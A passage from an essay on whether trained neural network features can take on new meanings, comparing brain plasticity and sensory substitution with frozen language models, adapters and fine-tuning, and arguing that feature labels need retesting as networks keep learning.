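People often cite brains as evidence for what networks can do. Set out as an argument, the analogy runs:

1. When a part of the nervous system gets input from a new source, its activity can come to stand for something new.
2. Trained artificial networks resemble nervous systems in the respects that make this possible.
3. So the features of a trained network can come to stand for something new when it gets new input.

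The first premise is reasonably safe if it is limited to that, but the second is much weaker. The blindfolded Braille learners are a good example of the first, and even Makin and Krakauer, who deny that the cortex reorganises, accept that an area can respond to a new input.

In sensory substitution, the device's code stays fixed and the user's brain learns to interpret it. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did nearly the opposite, freezing the language model and training the image network to produce a code that the model could already interpret. Unlike a brain, a frozen model does not change permanently with use, but it can still adapt within a single session. Four worked examples raised its accuracy on questions about pictures from 29.5 to 38.2 per cent. Accuracy rose almost as much, from 26.2 to 33.3 per cent, in a control given only black pictures, so most of the gain came from the text of the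 examples.

Networks in further training resemble brains more closely. But the blindfolded volunteers could still see normally after five days of Braille, while Roger and colleagues' model got worse at text as it learned to forecast. If the new use of a carrier usually coexists with the old one in brains but replaces it in fine-tuned networks, we can't infer much about one from the other. The conditions were not quite equal, though, because the volunteers went back to seeing and the model had no further practice at reading.

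Bach-y-Rita's users had to move the camera themselves before they perceived objects out in the room, whereas the adapters learned from still pictures that somebody else had taken. Koepke and colleagues mention a related idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that what an animal can do shapes what it perceives. But brains don't always need movement either, since the volunteers in Ortiz and colleagues' study learned to tell lines of pins apart while keeping their hands still. Captions may also give an adapter some of the information that a person gets by moving. Active control may matter more for whether a thing seems to be out in the world than for whether a pattern can represent it.

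Much of the evidence from people, including much of that for dominance and deference, consists of reports about what an experience feels like, and nothing comparable is available for a language model. Most theories of content do not require a feeling, so the lack of such reports matters less than it otherwise would. Without them, there are fewer human cases to argue from, mainly those in which disrupting a brain area makes people worse at a task. That kind of evidence is far easier to get for networks, since nobody can switch off 6,400 chosen cells in a Braille reader's visual cortex and leave the rest alone.

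Schwettmann and colleagues compare their experiment with a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the shapes she knew by touch. A study of people who gained sight through surgery found that they could not do this at first but learned to within days. Similarly, a language model gets nothing useful from pictures until an adapter is trained. The results are similar, but the newly sighted people learned in their own brains, while the learning for the language model took place in the adapter.

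Experiments on neural networks still support the argument's conclusion for some networks. For example, patterns in a frozen random network became useful for classifying photographs, and that result doesn't depend on how brains work. The analogy with brains is more useful for suggesting tests than as evidence. One such test is to check whether a feature keeps its old use after gaining a new one.

### Networks that keep learning

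A frozen network at least gives researchers a fixed object to label. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023), an essay on the difficulty of understanding minds that continue to grow, argues that some elements of such minds are never complete. An element, which may be a concept, a skill or a belief, is provisional if the mind ought to treat it as open to revision, even if it is never revised. For example, mathematicians repeatedly widened the concept of a function while keeping much of its original character. Fixing its meaning early would have ruled out the later uses.

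New ideas change the setting in which old ones work, which is one reason to expect revision. Code behaves differently when somebody rewrites a function it calls, even if the code itself stays the same. Similarly, if a mind starts to reject contradictory sets of statements, accepting a statement commits it to more than before. An observer who correctly understood an element of the mind may then be wrong about it, even though the element itself hasn't changed. tsvibt compares such a mind to Neurath's ship, which the crew must rebuild at sea one plank at a time.

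In the gate network, further training might leave unit 12 unchanged but alter the later layers so that they open the gate only if another unit detects a rider. An engineer who checked only unit 12's weights and activations would miss the change in how the network uses the unit.

The argument is general and includes no experiments, and how much revision to expect in real networks is an open question. Roger and colleagues found that small, restricted changes to the weights gave much of the benefit of full retraining, which suggests that many features stay in use, but they also found that features for text largely collapsed. tsvibt accepts that an observer can sometimes draw lasting conclusions about a changing mind. For example, we can expect a chess champion to win without knowing how he will revise his view of the position. A feature that is open to revision can also have a definite meaning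 now. "Horse" may be the right label for unit 12 in the current network, but someone has to test the label again after further training.
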